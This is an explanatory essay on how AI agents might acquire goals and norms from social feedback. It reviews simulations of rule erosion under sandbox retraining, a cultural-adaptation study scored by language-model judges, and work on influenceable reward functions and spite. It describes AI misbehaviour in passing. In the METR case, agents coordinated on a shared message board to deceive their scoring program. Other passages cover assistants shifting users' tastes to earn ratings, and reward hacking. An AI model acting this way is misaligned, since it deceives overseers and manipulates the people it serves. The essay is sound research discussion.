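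Matching people's verdicts in this way is an odd standard of good conduct. If four in five users want a certain kind of document sent, one in five copies of the agent will refuse to send it, whoever asks. This variation protects the lineage, as a mixed portfolio protects an investor, but it doesn't help the users who are refused.

### Fixed weights and learned trade-offs

An agent that cares only about its task does best in a *sandbox*, a test environment where a program checks only whether the agent finished the task. Among people, the agent's lineage dies out the first time they reward agents for following the rule.

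A designer could instead give the task and the rule fixed weights and use the softmax rule. The chance of doing the task is then

1/(1 + exp(−(a × task stakes − b × rule stakes)))

where the stakes measure, for example, how urgent the request is and how sensitive the document is. In a simulated environment, the best weights were a = 2.18 and b = 2.98. Take a document with rule stakes of 2.5, which people in this environment never want sent. The agent sends it 0.5% of the time when the task stakes are 1, 29% of the time when they are 3, and more than 99% of the time when they are 6. An urgent enough request will therefore override any rule.

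The third kind of agent learns from experience. If it has met a situation n times and people rewarded the task k of those times, it does the task with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula the visitor to the tea-drinking village used. If people have never rewarded sending the document in 139 occasions, the agent sends it with probability 1/141, however urgent the request.

Brennan and colleagues compared these agents across 144 situations, in 60 of which people never rewarded the task. After 20,000 generations, the learner's lineage was growing about 0.5% more slowly per generation than the best possible lineage, and the lineage with fixed weights about 7% more slowly. The learner needed about nine encounters with each situation to overtake the agent with fixed weights. In a situation it had never met, it did the task half the time.

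The comparison somewhat favours learning because the environment mixes absolute rules with gradual trade-offs, and a formula with only two weights can't represent both. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a more flexible formula might do better.

### How long the lesson lasts

A developer might train a socialised agent further in a sandbox that rewards it for breaking a rule it learned from people. After h lessons from people and then n in the sandbox, the agent breaks the rule with probability (n + 1)/(h + n + 2).

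| Lessons from people | Sandbox lessons before half the copies break the rule | Sandbox lessons before a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column grows much more slowly because small risks add up. After 100 lessons from people, the chance of a violation is about 1% on the first sandbox trial and rises by nearly one percentage point with each trial. These figures assume an evaluator checks one copy per trial. With 100 copies, the first violation comes roughly ten times sooner.

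The agent also has to give equal weight to all its lessons. An agent that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result will reverse within seven sandbox lessons, no matter how long people had taught it.

A designer could avoid this by forbidding the action. But if people want the action 5% of the time, the lineage dies out the first time they want it, after 20 encounters on average. A strong prior is a compromise. An agent that starts as if it had already seen people reward the rule 10,000 times is expected to break it 0.014 times in 139 encounters, compared with 4.5 times for an agent with a flat prior. However, the agent with the strong prior learns very slowly if the designer was wrong.

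Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the simulated environment. The networks differed in whether they learned to predict which choice people would reward or to repeat choices that had earned a reward, and in whether they kept training on their whole history or only on the latest result.

Rehearsal made the predictors much less likely to break the absolute rules. After about 21 sandbox lessons per situation, the predictor that rehearsed broke them 12% of the time, close to the rate the formula predicts. Those that didn't rehearse broke them more than 97% of the time after only three or four lessons.

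The network that repeated rewarded choices and rehearsed its history resisted retraining in the sandbox best, never breaking the rules there. But when the task stakes rose to 6, twice the highest value in its training, it did the forbidden task 69% of the time, compared with 9% for the predictor that rehearsed. An agent can therefore resist retraining and still break the rules in an unfamiliar situation. This matters for language models because developers who train them on human ratings usually reward the model's own answers, which is closer to training a network to repeat rewarded choices than to training a predictor.

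### A reputation score for language models

Real social feedback is usually less clear than a verdict on one of two actions. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) studies a language model that has to learn a culture's unstated norms by talking to someone. The study uses 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. Another language model wrote the scenarios from norms that people had described.

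In one scenario, the learner wants a freight contract from Stacey, a logistics director in New Zealand. She is friendly and jokes a lot, but expects clear figures, an appeal to common sense and no haggling once they have agreed. If the learner assumes from her manner that she isn't serious, she turns the learner down without explaining why. Each conversation lasts at most four exchanges. A judge, also a language model, then compares the transcript with a checklist. The score is 1 if the learner followed every norm, 0 if it missed some and −1 if it did anything offensive.

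The score never changes the learner's network. In the most successful method, the learner rereads the conversation after each session, sees how its reputation has changed, and writes down general norms that might explain the change. Before a later session, the program adds the notes from the two most similar sessions to the learner's instructions. In another method, the learner keeps and updates notes on the other person's beliefs and wishes during the conversation.

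The researchers tested six small models on 50 scenarios per culture and ran each scenario three times:

| Model | No memory | Notes on the other person | Norms written after each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

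Writing down norms helped every model, though both Llama models still offended slightly more often than they fully succeeded. Notes on the other person made the Llama models worse. Most of the improvement came by the second attempt, and a third attempt often added nothing.

The figures in the last two columns come from second and third attempts at the same scenarios, when the learner had its notes from earlier attempts. Scenarios it had never seen are a better test. In those, the saved norms raised the score by 0.12 for Gemma4-E4B, a little over half its gain in the table, and by 0.06 for Qwen3-8B, a third of its gain. Qwen3-8B did not improve in the Saudi scenarios.

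Knowing a norm also didn't guarantee that a model would follow it. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger and smaller models wrote norms that were about equally close to the real ones, but didn't use them equally well. Some of the written norms were only roughly right. For example, one real norm was that Japanese hosts often give a short speech of greeting before turning to business, but the learner wrote that guests should respect the host's pace and not take the initiative.

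### What a model's verdict leaves unproven

One language model, Gemma4-31B, simulated the human partner in these conversations and also served as the judge. Two people checked 60 of its verdicts and accepted 92%. A different language model checked 60 conversations with a positive score and found that the partner had given away a norm in about 8% of them.

These checks suggest that the judge applies its checklist fairly well. They don't show that somebody from Japan or Saudi Arabia would think better of the learner, because a checklist of up to three norms leaves out most of what makes a person good company. Gestures also take no effort in a text conversation, so a learner's writing that it offers its business card with both hands is weak evidence that it would take any trouble to be polite.

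The judge may also have rewarded a style it shares with some of the learners. The two Gemma learners, which come from the same family as the judge, scored highest. Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about the scenarios, which came from a closely related model. They point out that all three families improved, so a shared style can't explain the whole effect, though it could explain some of the differences between families.

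It is also unclear how much the learner gained from its reputation score. After each session, it saw the score along with the whole conversation, including any refusal. Liu and colleagues don't report a version in which the learner wrote norms without a score, or with scores assigned at random. If the learner had done as well that way, it would have been learning from the other person's reactions, and the score would have been unnecessary.

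### Has a goal changed?

Brennan and colleagues state that their agent has two fixed objectives, completing tasks and following rules, and that experience changes only the trade-off between them.

Even that much is doubtful in Liu and colleagues' study. The learner's instructions give it a goal, such as getting Stacey's contract, and also tell it to improve its reputation. It learns how to do both. If someone deleted the notes, it would behave as it did before. A supporter of the theory of appropriateness could object that a person's preferences also depend on memories, so deleting them would change the person too. But the notes describe what others expect, and someone can know what a host expects without caring about it.

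Three tests would help to tell a changed goal from behaviour that merely suits the circumstances.

| Test | How to run it with Liu and colleagues' learner | What a pass could still mean |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feedback | Keep the notes, but remove the reputation score and the instruction to improve it | The learner is following its notes out of habit |
| Change the setting | Use a situation where the old phrases and gestures don't fit | The learner has a general picture of what judges like |
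| Add pressure to defect | Have the other person grant the contract only if the learner breaks a norm | The pressure was too weak |

The first test is based on Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's distinction between what people do for outside rewards and what they take pride in when nobody is watching. As with the boy and the cake, the test works only if the agent believes nobody will find out.

For the second test, some evidence suggests that training can change more than the trained behaviour. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The partner always cooperated, so the model learned to betray it. Afterwards, the model was also more selfish when dividing money and in other tests of social preferences. This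 looks more like a change in how it weighed other people's welfare than a strategy for winning one game, though the model might instead have treated all such tests as games to win. Liu and colleagues' unseen scenarios are a less demanding version of this test, since the same judge used the same kind of checklist.

The third test is the most informative, and Liu and colleagues' design leaves it out. Their learner could get the contract only by following the norms, so the two never conflicted. Brennan and colleagues suggest keeping the importance of the rule constant, raising the value of the task, and measuring whether violations increase. They propose doing this with a language model trained first on human judgments and then in a sandbox, and again with the order reversed. They have not yet run the experiment.

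An agent can have a goal and still give way under pressure, just as a woman who values honesty might lie to save a life. An agent that never gives way may also be easy to exploit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism because few people would use an agent that always cooperates with partners who cheat. A good test would therefore include both a partner who tries to exploit the agent and one who tempts it to misbehave.

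### When an agent can change what people want

Both studies treat the people who give feedback as fixed. In Brennan and colleagues' model, nothing an agent does can alter what people reward, but a real assistant talks to its users every day and may change what they want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem that an AI's actions can change what a person wants. The reward for each step is R_θ, where θ stands for what the person wants at the time. The same step can be good under one value of θ and bad under another.

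Suppose an assistant suggests how a woman should spend each of the next 100 evenings. At first she rates an evening of reading at 6 and an evening of short videos at 4. After ten evenings of videos, she rates videos at 9 and reading at 2. If she reads every evening, her ratings don't change.

| Whose taste counts | Reading every evening | Videos every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on each evening | 600 | 10 × 4 + 90 × 9 = 850 |
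| The one she starts with | 600 | 400 |
| The one videos would give her | 200 | 900 |

An assistant trained to earn high ratings from a user will suggest videos that change her taste, because this makes her easier to please. She really does rate the videos highly, so this isn't quite the same as the reward hacking in which a learner went round in circles because its reward model was wrong.

The designer could tell the assistant to follow her original tastes. That would protect her reading, but it would also stop the assistant from helping her discover that she loves opera. If the assistant had to avoid influencing her at all, it could hardly suggest anything. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and concludes that all of them may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

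A socialised agent could run into the same problem. Suppose the document assistant keeps reassuring users that sharing is harmless, and after a year they no longer mind. They now reward it for sending documents in a larger share of cases, and the assistant learns to match that share. By Brennan and colleagues' measure it is perfectly adapted, even though it produced the judgments it is adapting to. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover agents that manipulate the people evaluating them.

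### Aims from other agents

Agents can also influence one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared message board and adopted the collective aim of deceiving the program that scored them. They accepted assignments from one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The incident shows that agents can adopt an aim from their peers without anyone intending it. It does not show whether any of them would have kept that aim in another setting.

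Researchers worry in particular about agents that become spiteful, which in the helper and hinderer model means putting a negative weight on another's reward. The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded £74,344 to Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how models acquire goals that concern others. She aims to find out, for example, whether a model that has seen more spiteful behaviour is more likely to acquire spite as a goal during later reinforcement learning. She doesn't seem to have published any results from the project yet. The model in Jiao and colleagues' related experiment learned to take more for itself, which is selfish rather than spiteful, and the game it was trained on gave it no reason to give up reward to make somebody else worse off.

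Another open question, listed in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, is whether the goals a system picks up early in training still shape it much later. If they do, developers should take most care over the first examples a model sees, but if later training erases those goals, early training in kindness will be wasted. The institute considers its work on spite only moderately more likely to do good than harm. One risk is that rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they think is less spiteful.

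### The case for letting goals develop

The strongest practical reason to shape an agent's goals through social feedback is that norms of conduct vary from place to place and nobody can write them all down. A single built-in rule about hiring relatives, for example, would be wrong in some places. A language model may also have read that people in New Zealand are informal without knowing that Stacey expects exact figures. Norms also change over time, and an agent that keeps learning can adapt to them.

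Designers who try to specify everything also have to choose numbers for conflicts they haven't thought of, such as the unusually urgent request that overrode Brennan and colleagues' fixed weights. The researchers' learner didn't need these numbers, but people had to give it a clear verdict many times in each kind of situation.

### The case against

An agent that can learn good conduct from people can also learn bad conduct. Liu and colleagues tested this incidentally. To check that Gemma4-E4B wasn't just relying on what it already knew about a culture, they rewrote 15 norms so that, for instance, customers were supposed to be rude. With memory, the model's average score rose from −0.42 to −0.03, though the sample was small and the score did not rise reliably from one attempt to the next. Still, the method worked for both polite and rude norms, and an agent that joined a company where staff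 routinely misled customers might learn to do the same.

People protect themselves partly by choosing whom to learn from. A designer could try to make an agent similarly selective, but somebody would still have to decide which teachers it should learn from. Brennan and colleagues' model records only how often people reward an action, so whoever gives the most feedback has the most influence.

Drift is a second problem. Their results suggest that an agent should remember its old lessons if developers want its conduct to last, but forget them if developers want it to keep up with changing norms. An agent can't do both perfectly, and one that forgets quickly needs people to keep teaching it for as long as it is in use.

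Such agents are also harder to predict. A test before release shows how an agent behaves at that point, but two copies working in different offices may later learn to resolve the same conflict differently. Liu and colleagues' method helps here because the learned norms are sentences that someone can read and delete. Reading them is only a partial safeguard, since the models didn't always act on what they had written.

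A designer can fix some of an agent's values and let it learn others. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) places methods on a scale from rules written entirely by hand to values learned entirely from data, and recommends combining the two. Brennan and colleagues similarly would forbid an action if it would do great harm and the designer is confident that people never want it, and would let the agent learn where people disagree or may change their minds. On that principle, an assistant could learn from its users how to greet a client but could never learn to release a patient's records. It is less clear what the assistant should do when a user asks for help getting his brother a job, because people disagree about whether that is a local custom or should be forbidden.
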